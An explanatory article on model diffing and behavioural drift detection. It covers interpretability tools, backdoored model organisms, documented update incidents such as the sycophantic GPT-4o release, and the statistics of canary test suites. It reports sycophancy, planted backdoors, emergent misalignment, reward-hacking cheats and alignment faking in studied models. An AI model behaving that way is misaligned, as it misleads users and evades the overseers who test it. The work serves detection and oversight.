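# Model diffing and behavioural drift detection: how to tell what a continually updated AI model has learned

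## What is there to compare when a model is updated?

Model diffing is the comparison of two AI models, usually two versions of the same one, to find out what changed between them. A related practice, behavioural drift detection, measures whether a model behaves in a particular way more or less often than an earlier version, called the reference model. Most work on both concerns large language models, the text-generating systems behind OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude. Companies keep changing these systems after release, and a change that improves one thing can also introduce something nobody intended. Developers run tests before each release, but people write those tests, so they only cover risks that somebody has already thought of, as Anthropic's *A “diff” tool for AI* (2026) points out.

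### From weights to words

A language model writes text one token at a time, where a token is a word or piece of a word. It scores every token in its vocabulary as a possible continuation of the text so far, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats. The model's weights are the numbers that determine these scores, and a large model has billions of them. Training adjusts the weights a little at a time over many examples. They then stay fixed until somebody trains the model again. A checkpoint is a copy of the weights saved at one point in training.

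Activations are the numbers a model computes on the way from a text to a prediction, so they differ for every text. Nearly all current language models are transformers, which process text in a stack of layers. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on model internals, describe the residual stream as the channel through which the layers exchange information. It is a running vector for each token. It starts as an encoding of the token, and each layer adds the output of an attention block, which moves information between tokens, and of a multi-layer perceptron (MLP), which transforms the information held at one token. Leaving aside a rescaling step, the stream at layer L is a plain sum:

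h(L) = h(0) + [Attn(1) + MLP(1)] + … + [Attn(L) + MLP(L)]

Two versions of a model with the same architecture have residual streams of the same width, so a researcher can feed both the same text and subtract one version's activation vector from the other's.

The model uses the final state of the stream to compute a logit, or score, for each token in the vocabulary. A function called softmax turns these logits into probabilities by raising *e* to the power of each one and dividing by the total. Suppose a medical assistant has only two possible next words, "doctor" with a logit of 3 and "rest" with a logit of 1. The probability of "doctor" is then about 0.88. After an update the logits are 2.5 and 1.5, and the probability falls to about 0.73. If the system always picks the most likely word, its users see the same output as before. If it samples according to the probabilities, "rest" turns up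 in 27 per cent of answers instead of 12, which takes a fair number of answers to notice. *Diff Mining* (2026) compares models by their logits because small shifts in them can reveal changes that don't show in the outputs, even on text unrelated to the changed behaviour.

### Who can see what

Few people besides a model's developer can look at all of this. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, sort an outside evaluator's access by depth. Black-box access means sending prompts and reading answers. Grey-box access adds a limited view of the internals, such as logits or some activations. White-box access gives the evaluator all the activations and lets them fine-tune the model with an objective of their own. *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing* (2026) also counts the weights as part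 of white-box access, and adds "outside-the-box" access to code, documentation, training data and the developer's own test results. Most current third-party evaluations get black-box access, according to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026).

(The term "grey-box" is slippery. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) uses it for someone who holds the logs, prompts and tool records of a deployed system but none of the model's internals, which is the usual position of a business running another company's model.)

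API customers, who send requests to the model through a provider's programming interface, have even less access. Some receive log probabilities, the logarithms of the softmax values, as well as text. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) checked the endpoints (addresses at which a provider serves a model) on OpenRouter, a gateway to more than 60 providers, and found that 23 per cent of the endpoints they could reach return log probabilities for the 5 to 20 most likely tokens.

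| | Developer | Outside auditor | API customer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outputs | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Logits or log probabilities | All | With grey-box access | Sometimes, for the likeliest tokens |
| Activations | All | Some with grey-box, all with white-box access | No |
| Weights | Yes | Rarely | No |
| Training data, internal test results | Yes | As far as the developer discloses them | No |
| The earlier version | Yes | If the developer supplies it | While the provider still offers it |

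Open-weight models are the exception, since anyone can download them and look inside.

The bottom row of the table is easy to overlook. A customer who never saved the old version's answers may have nothing to compare the new version with. Auditors can also be short of time. Charnock and colleagues note that the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI treats 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations, while outside evaluators of Claude Sonnet 4.5 had one week. But during a longer window, the developer may keep changing the model and release something different from what the evaluators tested. Charnock and colleagues also suggest that black-box access might be enough for a minor update to an existing model. That seems reasonable only if somebody already knows the update is minor, which is much of what the comparison has to establish.

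### How a deployed model changes

The most visible kind of change is a scheduled new version. For instance, OpenAI announced GPT-5.6 Sol for ChatGPT in its *Model Release Notes* on July 9, 2026. Anyone who reads such a notice knows when to run a comparison.

Providers make other updates without announcing them or changing the model's name. Some names are openly aliases. According to OpenAI's *Changelog*, requests for "gpt-5.6" go to a model called "gpt-5.6-sol", and a company could later point such an alias at a different model without its customers changing their code. Many providers also offer version-pinned endpoints, which signal that the model will stay the same, but customers have had few ways to check. Chauvin and colleagues list reasons why a provider might change the model anyway, including new hardware, a response to a newly discovered way around the safety rules, or a switch to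 a quantised model, whose weights are stored at lower precision to save money. Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, add that a provider may discreetly serve a fine-tuned variant. When Chauvin and colleagues queried 189 endpoints every hour for more than four months, their test flagged 9 likely changes across 14 endpoints at the provider Fireworks and 11 across 71 endpoints at another provider, Chutes.

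A company can also retrain a model repeatedly on its users' ratings, collecting new ones after each deployment. Each update may change the model only slightly, so the choice of reference model matters a great deal. If the rate of some bad behaviour rises by half a percentage point a week, no comparison with the previous week's version will look alarming, but after a year the rate will be 26 points higher. Only a comparison with a fixed version from before the retraining began would show the full increase.

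Behaviour can also change while the weights stay the same, in which case comparing checkpoints would show no difference. Some assistants keep notes on a user or a task, and the surrounding software inserts those notes into later prompts. A developer can rewrite the system prompt, the standing instructions that precede every conversation, as happened in three incidents in 2025 with the version of xAI's Grok deployed on X. Charnock and colleagues note that changes to scaffolding, the software that builds a model's prompts and runs its tools, can also significantly alter the same model's performance.

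When developers change the weights of a finished model, they usually fine-tune it, continuing its training on a smaller, more specialised set of examples. Full fine-tuning can change every weight. LoRA (low-rank adaptation) freezes the original weights and trains a small correction to them. For a weight matrix W with *d* rows and *k* columns, the correction is the product of two thin matrices, B (*d* by *r*) and A (*r* by *k*), where *r* is much smaller than *d* or *k*. The updated matrix is W + BA. With *d* and *k* both 4,096 and *r* set to 8, full fine-tuning adjusts 16.8 million numbers and LoRA adjusts 65,536, about 0.4 per cent as many. The effects need not be equally small or limited to the subject of the training data. The product BA can alter every entry of W, and Chauvin and colleagues cite earlier evidence that fine-tuning in one domain affects a model's answers in others.

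### Features, steering and planted behaviours

A human reader can't make sense of two models' billions of raw weights, or of their raw activations. Single neurons are not much help either, because one neuron often responds to several concepts that have no obvious connection. Researchers therefore look for features, which are directions in activation space that each correspond to a recognisable concept.

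A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that searches for such directions. Its encoder turns an activation vector *h* into a list *z* of feature strengths, nearly all of them zero. Its decoder D then tries to rebuild *h* by adding up the directions of the few active features. Training minimises

‖h − D(z)‖² + λ‖z‖₁

where the first term penalises a poor reconstruction, the second penalises the total strength of the features in use, and λ sets the balance between them. The dictionary is larger than the space it describes. Barez and colleagues give four to eight features per dimension as standard for a model's middle layers. A crosscoder extends the idea to two or more models at once, with one shared dictionary. The survey also warns that many of the features an SAE extracts may be illusory, or may play no causal part in what the model does.

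Steering tests whether a feature affects a model's behaviour. While the model generates text, the researcher adds a multiple of the feature's direction to the residual stream and observes how the output changes. If adding the "refusal" direction makes the model turn down harmless requests, and removing it makes the model comply with requests it used to refuse, then that direction influences refusal, though it might be only one part of the mechanism.

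Detection methods are also hard to test, because nobody has a complete list of the unwanted behaviours a real model has learned. Researchers therefore build model organisms, which are models deliberately trained to have a known hidden behaviour, and check whether the method finds it. The behaviour is often a backdoor, which appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. For example, a medical assistant might recommend one brand of painkiller only if the prompt mentions a certain clinic. An auditor who didn't know the clinic's name could ask thousands of questions and see nothing odd. Charnock and colleagues cite evidence that black-box methods are unreliable at finding backdoors. Success on a model organism is only limited evidence that a method will work on real unwanted behaviours, because a behaviour planted in a short, narrow training run may be easier to spot than one learned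 unintentionally during a broad one.

### Whether it changed, what changed, and whether that is harmful

Suppose the company that makes the medical assistant fine-tunes it on 10,000 new examples of advice about minor ailments. A hospital that uses the assistant could ask whether anything changed, what changed, or whether the change is harmful. These questions are easy to confuse, and evidence that answers one may be useless for another.

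The company can find out whether anything changed just by comparing two files. The hospital has to send the same prompts before and after and apply a statistical test, because answers vary by chance and even log probabilities fluctuate between identical requests. Such tests can be extremely sensitive. Chauvin and colleagues sent the single letter "x" as a prompt, asked for one token back, and could detect changes as small as one step of fine-tuning. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) uses only output tokens and looks for prompts at which even a tiny change to the model shifts the distribution of answers. But the hospital can't learn anything about the model's answers on minor ailments from its reply to "x", and new graphics processors could produce the same test result as a change to the model. Chauvin and colleagues don't try to distinguish these causes. After an announced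 update, the test result is nearly useless because everyone already knows that the model changed.

Finding out what changed means searching for a description such as "the assistant now recommends home treatment more often to patients over 70". *Diff Mining* stresses that a subtle change may show only in specific contexts, which can be rare and unanticipated. Internal evidence can narrow the search. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) relies on an earlier finding by Minder and colleagues that a narrow fine-tune shifts a model's activations even on unrelated text, most strongly at the first few tokens, and that the shift can reveal what the fine-tune was about. For the assistant, the shift might suggest the topic "minor ailments, staying at home". Someone would then have to confirm the description by counting how often each version recommends home treatment on fresh prompts.

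Even if the count confirms that the new version recommends home treatment to older patients more often, it doesn't show whether the change is harmful. New clinical guidelines may recommend more home treatment, or the change may keep people with early sepsis away from a hospital. Comparing the two models can't settle this, which requires clinicians, a standard of care and an estimate of what happens to patients. A matched benign control can help test whether the new advice data caused the shift. The company fine-tunes the old version in the same way on harmless data, and if the shift appears there too, the new advice data probably didn't cause it.

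The harm may also lie outside medicine, since training on a narrow task can change behaviour beyond that task. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a survey chapter on model comparison, describes an evaluation of such changes.

In it, a language-model judge scored answers to eight diagnostic prompts. The evaluators dropped answers that scored below 50 for coherence, then counted the remaining answers as misaligned if they scored below 30 for alignment. Different prompts or cut-offs would change the measured amount of harm. Feature comparisons have a related problem. Anthropic reports that a single comparison can turn up thousands of features unique to one model, of which perhaps only a small fraction correspond to meaningful risks.

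### Where the term comes from, and what it takes for granted

The word "diff" comes from programming, where a diff tool lists the lines that differ between two versions of a program. Anthropic gives the example of a programmer who reviews the 50 lines that changed and leaves the other million alone. *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing* (Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues, 2024), a preliminary research note from Anthropic, proposes reviewing a model's safety similarly, by concentrating on how the model differs from a version already in use. The idea goes back to earlier work by Chris Olah, who co-wrote the note. According to the note, OpenAI's Clarity team first articulated the problem in 2018, and Olah proposed the idea as a safety strategy at a workshop in Iceland in 2019.

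In November 2019, Evan Hubinger, posting as evhub (2019), gave an early public description of model diffing in *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety*. Olah was leading the Clarity team by then, and Hubinger presented model diffing as a way for an overseer to track, in terms of high-level concepts, how a model changes over training. The post also describes an "auditing game", in which one researcher secretly modifies a network and another tries to identify the modification from the internals alone. Today's model organisms serve much the same purpose. Usage of the term "model diffing" still varies. The LessWrong topic page *Model Diffing* records a narrower sense that covers only internal changes from fine-tuning, whereas *Diff Mining* applies the term to a comparison of logits.

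Comparing two versions of a model is attractive because most of what it has learned, such as grammar, geography and arithmetic, should be much the same in both and drop out of the comparison. Some evidence for this comes from work cited by Lindsey and colleagues, which shows that SAEs trained on a base model largely carry over to its fine-tuned descendants. This suggests that fine-tuning leaves most of the internal structure in place. They call this grounds for hope, which seems a fair assessment of the evidence.

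Even a few changes to a model may affect how it uses the features it already had, and Barez and colleagues count this among the differences that model diffing looks for. An old, harmless feature can become a problem because something new now triggers it. Anthropic compares the task to editing a new edition of an encyclopedia, but there only the new entries can contain new errors.

The encyclopedia comparison also depends on the current edition being "trusted", in Anthropic's word. If the reference model already has a backdoor and the update doesn't change it, the two versions behave identically on the trigger and the comparison doesn't reveal the backdoor. Someone must therefore have examined the earlier version by other means, which is the hard job that diffing was supposed to avoid. They might have to do this only once, provided that later comparisons catch any problems each update introduces.

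## What unintended changes have updates caused?

Most documented cases come from outsiders who had answers from an earlier version to compare, and from companies that published an account of what went wrong. These cases probably under-represent subtle changes, which are more likely to go unnoticed.

### GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 between March and June 2023

Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023), in *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, sent the same questions to the March and June versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the two models then behind ChatGPT. In their best-known result, GPT-4's accuracy at judging whether each of 1,000 numbers was prime fell from 84 per cent in March to 51 per cent in June. The prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning, but the June version mostly skipped it, and its average answer shrank from 638 characters to 4. It also called nearly every number composite, which would score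 about 50 per cent because half the numbers were prime. The drop therefore doesn't mean that GPT-4 had lost its ability to do arithmetic. GPT-3.5's accuracy on the same task rose from 50 to 76 per cent.

The share of GPT-4's coding solutions that ran as delivered and passed their tests fell from 52 to 10 per cent. But the June version had started to wrap its code in formatting marks, and once Chen and colleagues removed these, 70 per cent of the solutions passed. The update would therefore have disrupted a business that fed the answers straight into other software, but given better code to a programmer copying it out of a chat window.

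The share of opinion-poll questions that GPT-4 answered also fell, from 98 per cent in March to 22 per cent in June. GPT-3.5 kept answering them, but 27 per cent of its opinions changed. Chance can't account for most of that difference, because when Chen and colleagues ran each version of GPT-3.5 twice, its answers differed between runs on only 2.8 per cent (March) and 7 per cent (June) of the questions. On a medical licensing exam, GPT-4's accuracy dropped by only about four points, but 12 per cent of its answers changed, because the new version corrected some old mistakes and made new ones.

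The comparison was possible because OpenAI offered the March and June versions side by side. The study doesn't establish whether OpenAI's tests missed these changes or the company saw and accepted them. *ChatLog* (2023), which tracked ChatGPT over the same year, found that its scores moved in steps, between March and April and again between June and July. In the first step, its score on one reading-comprehension test fell from 58 to 48.

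### The sycophantic GPT-4o update

On April 24, 2025, OpenAI began to roll out an update to GPT-4o that made ChatGPT noticeably more sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published a few days earlier.

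The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone. One added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a reward signal in reinforcement learning, the stage of training that makes highly rated answers more likely. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

Before the launch, OpenAI ran offline evaluations, which tested the model on stored sets of questions, and the results generally looked good. It also ran an A/B test, giving the new version to a small number of users and comparing their reactions with other users'. Those who got the new version seemed to like it. This was weak evidence, because OpenAI judged such tests partly by thumbs ratings, the same kind of signal that the training had just started to reward, so a model that had learned to please its raters would do well. OpenAI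 had no deployment test for sycophancy, although its staff had discussed the risk and its published guidelines for model behaviour discourage it. The only warning came from some expert testers, who said that the model "felt" slightly off. OpenAI launched it anyway, and later called this the wrong decision.

Staff then watched early usage and user feedback for two days. By Sunday, April 27, they had seen enough to change the system prompt, and on Monday they began to restore the earlier version. The problem was fairly conspicuous, but it was exposed only when real users had the update. OpenAI had expected the update to be subtle and hadn't announced it prominently.

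### Anthropic's infrastructure bugs

A model can also get worse without retraining. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three bugs in the systems that serve Claude. On August 5, 2025, the first bug sent 0.8 per cent of Sonnet 4 requests to servers with the wrong configuration. A routine change to the distribution of traffic increased that share, which reached 16 per cent in the worst hour, on August 31. The second bug occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that made no sense in context, so a user writing in English might see a Thai word in the answer. The third sometimes made the software that selects the most likely tokens leave out the most likely one.

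Users noticed these faults first and began to complain in early August, but Anthropic couldn't tell their reports from the usual variation in feedback and only opened an investigation late in the month. Its evaluations missed the degradation, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. Anthropic also tries changes on small "canary" groups before a wider release, but a fault that affects 0.8 per cent of requests would appear in only about four out of 500. The average rate also understates how badly some users were affected, because once a request had gone to the wrong server, the user's follow-up messages were likely to go there too.

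### Different behaviour under the same name

In *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026) studied how ChatGPT responds to people who are slipping into delusions or conspiracy theories. The model Kimi K2 played the user in 20-turn conversations with 14 different openings. GPT-5 graded ChatGPT's replies for harmful behaviour, such as treating a delusion as true, and for helpful behaviour, such as pushing back or suggesting outside help. In August 2025, the API version of ChatGPT-5 showed about ten times as much harmful behaviour as helpful. In October, the ratio was roughly reversed, although the endpoint name was the same.

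Fourteen conversations are too few to measure the size of the change precisely. But ChatGPT-4o scored about the same on both dates, so a difference in testing is less likely to have caused the reversal. According to OpenAI's documentation, the endpoint points to whichever version of GPT-5 ChatGPT currently uses, so the model could have changed between tests. The change was an improvement, and the researchers noticed it only because one of them had published the August results. Announced versions don't always improve on their predecessors. *DelusionEval* (2026) found that delusional content rose from 32 per cent in GPT-4 Turbo to about 50 per cent in GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, then fell to 16 per cent in GPT-5.4.

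*A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics* (Liu, 2026) reports a larger reversal on weaker evidence. An AI agent chose among 11 prompting strategies, GPT-4o judged each answer against a standard one, and the agent came to favour the strategies that won. Liu measured how far preferences formed on text tasks distorted those on visual tasks, using a scale on which zero means no effect and 0.5 or more is substantial. Eight runs in May 2026 averaged 1.18, while eight runs in June with the same endpoint name all gave exactly zero.

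Liu considers a silent update to GPT-4o the only plausible explanation, but there are others. The requests went through a third-party proxy, and when Liu reached the same named version through another service on June 27, the effect was back. The procedure involves random sampling, so eight results of exactly zero could also mean that the proxy had stopped returning usable verdicts and the agent's preferences never moved. Liu discarded another GPT-4o result of zero as a data artifact. Chishti, Oyinloye and Li (2026), in *Test Before You Deploy*, draw a similar inference from even less evidence. A database function written by Claude Sonnet 4 passed all its tests one day and failed one the next, which they take as a sign of a silent infrastructure change. They ran each prompt only three to five times, so chance could also explain the difference.

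The most recent case is better documented. Vasilyev (2026), in *Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms*, asked five chatbot configurations twice a day for 30 days, from September 13, 2026, to score the same 40 presidential actions and 15 imagined reforms. Three services changed during the month:

- Mistral's chatbot began to write comments three to four times as long, with lower confidence, on the day its interface changed.
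- Claude Sonnet 5 wrote longer comments on six days, and on those same days it gave a different date when asked where its knowledge ended.
- Claude Opus 5 became markedly more neutral on five days in the week before Anthropic released Opus 5.5. At its highest effort setting, the share of actions it scored as having no lasting effect rose from at most 2.5 per cent to 14 per cent.

The change in Opus left no other trace. The model's comments stayed the same length and it reported the same knowledge date throughout, so only someone already collecting its judgments could have seen the shift. Vasilyev looked at the data before choosing the five days, which exaggerates the contrast. But comparing all days before the release with all days after it still showed significant differences on 11 of 12 measures. The cause of the shift is unknown.

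### Narrow training, broad effects

The causes of unintended changes are hard to identify in deployed systems, because a company often changes several things at once and outsiders can't see which. In the laboratory, researchers can change only the training data and observe what unintended changes follow.

In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o and several other models on answers that contained insecure code. The models then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming, including claims that AI should enslave humanity. The researchers called this emergent misalignment. On eight questions chosen to bring it out, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers about 20 per cent of the time. As *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) recounts, the effect did not appear when the training code was secure, or when it was insecure but presented as educational. This last result suggests that the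 models picked up something about the intention behind the code.

The effect varies a great deal between models. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) reviews the follow-up work, including an experiment by Dickson on nine open-weight models. After training on insecure code, they gave misaligned answers 0.68 per cent of the time, compared with 0.07 per cent before. The topic of the training data also matters. Insecure code had relatively little effect on Qwen 2.5 models, according to Dickson's reading of the original study, but Nghiem and colleagues made one of them misaligned by training it on bad medical advice.

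Qi and colleagues found in 2023 that fine-tuning even on ordinary, harmless instructions can weaken a model's refusals. After they trained GPT-3.5 Turbo on Alpaca, a public set of everyday requests and answers, the share of harmful requests it fully complied with rose from 5.5 to 31.8 per cent. This may be the most relevant of the laboratory results for a company that fine-tunes a model to give better customer service, because it involves no unusual data.

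Misalignment can also follow from a flaw in the training process. MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic used reinforcement learning to train a model on real coding tasks where it could cheat, for example by making a test report success without solving the problem. Kaplan reports that after the model learned to cheat, it became misaligned on six evaluations, including tests of sabotage and of pretending to share its developers' aims. The researchers had taught the model about such cheats beforehand and chosen tasks they knew were vulnerable, so the experiment shows that this can happen, but not how often.

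One strange effect is subliminal learning, which Cloud, Le and colleagues described in 2025. They instructed a "teacher" model to love owls and had it write sequences of numbers. They filtered out everything except numbers and punctuation, then fine-tuned a "student", a fresh copy of the original model, on what remained. The student named the owl as its favourite animal more than 60 per cent of the time, up from 12 per cent before fine-tuning. Misalignment passed from teacher to student in the same way, even after the researchers removed numbers with sinister associations, such as 666. The transfer generally failed when teacher and student came from different base models. This is only limited reassurance because, as Kaplan points out, developers increasingly train models on the models' own filtered outputs.

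### What makes a change hard to see

A test can miss a rare change by luck. If a model gives misaligned answers 0.68 per cent of the time, a tester who asks 100 questions has about an even chance of seeing none.

More questions don't help if they all come from a context in which the model behaves well. MacDiarmid and colleagues gave their cheating model further safety training on chat-style prompts. It then looked aligned in chat evaluations but remained misaligned when it worked as an agent, carrying out tasks with tools. In Dickson's experiment, the rate of misaligned answers doubled when the prompt specified a structured data format. Conversation length can matter too, because a test that stops after one reply misses any later change in behaviour. One of Kirgis and colleagues' graders noted that ChatGPT-4o calmed a troubled user and recommended professional help for about five turns, then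 began to escalate around the seventh.

An average can hide a change concentrated in one trait. In a preliminary experiment, Kaplan measured seven aspects of alignment before and after harmful fine-tuning and found clear shifts in two of them, but the overall score didn't move. Averages can also hide changes in capabilities. Chishti and colleagues found that Claude's database and login code stayed stable from one version to the next, while its structured data output often broke.

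Reading the training data instead of testing the model would have caught the insecure code but not the preference for owls, and nobody reading the Alpaca dataset would guess that training on it weakens refusals. Filters that look for harmful content have the same limitation.

The sycophancy in the GPT-4o update was easier to detect than any of these cases, because it appeared in ordinary conversations often enough for OpenAI to recognise it within days. Expert testers had sensed that something was wrong before the launch, but OpenAI released the update because none of its launch tests measured sycophancy.

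## How small a change can a fixed set of test questions detect?

OpenAI could have looked for sycophancy before it launched the GPT-4o update by asking the old and new versions the same questions and comparing their answers. A fixed set of questions for such comparisons, small enough to rerun after every update, is called a canary suite. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) recommends one to businesses that build on other companies' models, because a provider's update can change a model's "personality" without warning. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) proposes a similar "frozen regression suite", to run whenever the model, the prompt templates or the underlying documents change. The new answers can be worded differently from the old ones, but they shouldn't contain new factual errors, weaker refusals or more leaks of private data.

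A handful of prompts is enough to detect a large change. Chishti and colleagues ran a small set on several versions of Claude and found that Sonnet 4 wrote JavaScript where the prompt called for Python. Small changes are harder to detect because a model's answers vary even when the model hasn't changed.

The word "canary" has two other uses in this field. Miners took canaries into coal mines because dangerous gases affected the birds sooner than people, and software companies borrowed the word for releasing an update to a small share of users first. Anthropic's canary groups work this way. In an example from Google's *Canarying Releases*, a faulty update fails 20 per cent of the requests it handles but receives 5 per cent of the traffic, so only 1 per cent of all requests fail. Unlike a canary release, a canary suite exposes no users to the update, but it can only detect changes in the situations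 its questions describe. The second use is the canary string, a unique code that the makers of a benchmark (a standard test for comparing models) put in its files so that developers can find those files and keep them out of training data.

### Questions, paraphrases and a scorer

Suppose the hospital from the earlier example wants to know whether a new version of its medical assistant sends fewer seriously ill patients to a doctor. Somebody writes a stem, a question that tests this tendency in one situation, such as what to do about a feverish 74-year-old who has become confused. They add several paraphrases so that the result doesn't depend on one wording. Each version then answers every paraphrase, preferably more than once. A scorer, usually another language model with written instructions, labels whether each answer recommends urgent care. The drift is the difference between the two versions'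 shares of answers that do.

Chance affects this difference in two ways, which Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, separates. The hospital might have picked unusually easy questions, and the model might have given unusually good answers to them. With *n* questions and *K* answers to each, the variance of one version's average score is

[Var(x) + E(σ²)/K] / n

where *x* is the model's expected score on a question and σ² is the variance of its answers to that question. Asking each question more often shrinks only the second term, while adding questions shrinks both. In Miller's example, where the model's success rates are spread evenly between 0 and 100 per cent, even unlimited answers per question would remove only two-thirds of the variance. It may seem easier to turn down the temperature, the setting that controls how random the answers are. Miller advises against this, since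 it changes the behaviour under test and can make the differences between questions larger.

Asking both versions the same questions makes a small change much easier to detect when few answers differ between versions. Suppose the number of good answers to 100 questions falls from 80 to 72. If each version had answered its own set of questions, the standard error of the difference, roughly the typical size of an error due to chance, would be about 6 points, so a fall of 8 could easily be due to chance. If both versions answered the same questions, and eight answers got worse while none got better, the standard error is only 2.7 points, and the fall is about three times as large. But if 28 answers got worse and 20 got better, the standard error is nearly 7 points, and chance could again easily explain the fall.

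Wang (2025) calculates in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* that two models must differ by 11 points on HumanEval, a coding test with 164 questions, for an unpaired comparison to be statistically significant. Comparing the models question by question and averaging several answers to each question reduces this to between 2 and 4 points. The reduction can be larger for closely related models. When Wang compared two training runs that started from the same checkpoint, the choice of questions caused only about a sixth as much error as variation between answers to the same question, and repeated sampling can remove most of the error from that variation.

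Six paraphrases of a stem provide less evidence than six independent questions, because a model that mishandles the confused 74-year-old in one wording will probably mishandle her in the other five. Analysts therefore treat the stem as the unit and calculate clustered standard errors. On DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage, Miller found that the clustered standard error was three times the naive one. Kaplan points out that the same problem affects Betley and colleagues' original measurement of emergent misalignment, which used only eight questions, however many answers the researchers collected.

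All this assumes that the questions are a sample used to measure a wider tendency. A bank that only cares whether its model handles 50 particular forms correctly can ignore the error from sampling questions because, as Wang notes, there is no larger set to generalise to.

### Why 2.8 standard errors

A suite's minimum detectable drift is the smallest true change that it would detect with a stated probability, usually 80 per cent. In a conventional two-sided test at the 5 per cent level, an analyst reports a change only if the measured difference is at least 1.96 standard errors from zero. If the true drift were exactly 1.96 standard errors, the measured value would fall short about half the time. For it to clear the threshold 80 per cent of the time, the true drift has to be another 0.84 standard errors larger. So

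minimum detectable drift = (1.96 + 0.84) × s/√n = 2.8 × s/√n

where *s* is the standard deviation of the differences between the two versions, stem by stem, and *n* is the number of stems. Because *n* is under a square root, halving the minimum detectable drift takes four times as many stems. A suite of 30 stems that can detect a drift of 8 points needs 120 to detect 4 points and 480 to detect 2. An analyst who wants a 90 per cent chance of detection instead of 80 has to accept a minimum 16 per cent larger, or write more stems.

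The number of questions needed depends heavily on *s*. In Miller's example, *s* is 33 points, and detecting a 3-point difference takes 969 independent questions. In the best case below, Kaplan could detect about the same difference with 30 stems, because *s* was only about 6 points.

A suite that covers many tendencies also has more chances of a false alarm. If it tests 20 of them separately at the 5 per cent level, and the tests are independent, an unchanged model will set off at least one alarm 64 per cent of the time. Corrections for this exist, and *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing test results, includes the common ones along with a calculator for the number of questions needed. They make each test stricter, though. With 20 tests, keeping the overall false-alarm rate at 5 per cent takes nearly twice as many questions per tendency. (Rerunning the suite after every update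 multiplies the tests again, which is a problem for continuous monitoring.)

### A suite tested on known amounts of drift

Few studies of behavioural drift report how small a change they could have detected. Kaplan set out to measure this by changing models by known amounts. The design comes from an earlier study, *A Calibrated Instrument for Measuring How Inference Optimizations Affect Output Quality* (Kaplan, 2026), which examined whether cheaper ways of running a model make its answers worse.

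The new study used two small open-weight models. Qwen3.5-9B can reason step by step before it answers, and an operator can switch this reasoning off. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct always answers directly. Kaplan measured three tendencies:

- Self-interest: whether the model turns down resources, access or influence that its task doesn't require. This battery had 30 stems with six paraphrases each.
- Acceptance of oversight: whether it accepts that its operator may stop or modify it. This one also had 30 stems with six paraphrases each.
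- Harmful requests: whether it refuses them. This used 35 single questions from HarmBench, a public test, without paraphrases.

Every version answered each question twice. A larger model, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, then labelled each reply as aligned or not. For self-interest questions, a reply counted as aligned only if it declined the extra resource without hedging.

To create drift, Kaplan fine-tuned the models on 6,000 medical questions, using correct and subtly harmful answers published by Turner and colleagues. Kaplan varied the share of harmful answers, or dose, from 0 to 100 per cent and kept the questions and the amount of training the same. The model trained only on correct answers was the matched benign control.

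Before looking for drift, Kaplan ran a null test by comparing each version's two sets of replies. The model had not changed between them, so the true difference was zero. Across 40 model configurations, the measured difference in self-interest averaged 0.6 points, but a typical single comparison was off by about 3 points in either direction. Two of the 40 differences were statistically significant, the number expected by chance at the 5 per cent level.

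The minimum detectable drift in self-interest was about 3 points for Qwen with reasoning on, 6.5 to 8 points for Qwen with reasoning off, and 8 to 11 points for Llama. Qwen with reasoning on gave the aligned answer about 95 per cent of the time, so its score varied little by chance, whereas Llama gave the aligned answer only about 63 per cent of the time. Detecting a 5-point drift in the noisier cases would take 50 to 140 stems. The harmful-request test could detect only drifts of 11 to 23 points. It would probably miss a new version that complied with one extra harmful request in ten.

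A more consistent scorer would not have helped much. When the scorer labelled the same 600 replies again, it gave 98.5 per cent of them the same label, and it accounted for only 2 to 16 per cent of the variability. Kaplan argues that a scorer's constant biases cancel out because they affect both versions equally. This holds for a bias that adds the same amount to both scores, but some errors shrink the measured drift. On the separate medical questions, the scorer identified only 77 per cent of answers known to be harmful, so a real rise of 10 points would show up as about 8.

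### Reasoning hid most of the drift

The table gives the change in Qwen's aligned answers on self-interest, compared with the model trained only on correct advice. It also gives the share of Qwen's answers that were harmful on 240 medical questions that were not in the training data.

| Harmful share of training data | 25% | 50% | 75% | 90% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-interest, reasoning on (points) | 0.0 | −0.9 | −1.2 | −8.7 | −12.1 |
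| Self-interest, reasoning off (points) | −4.7 | −15.0 | −30.4 | −36.1 | −42.9 |
| Harmful medical answers, reasoning on | 0% | 0% | 2% | 4% | 7% |
| Harmful medical answers, reasoning off | 8% | 25% | 42% | 51% | 54% |

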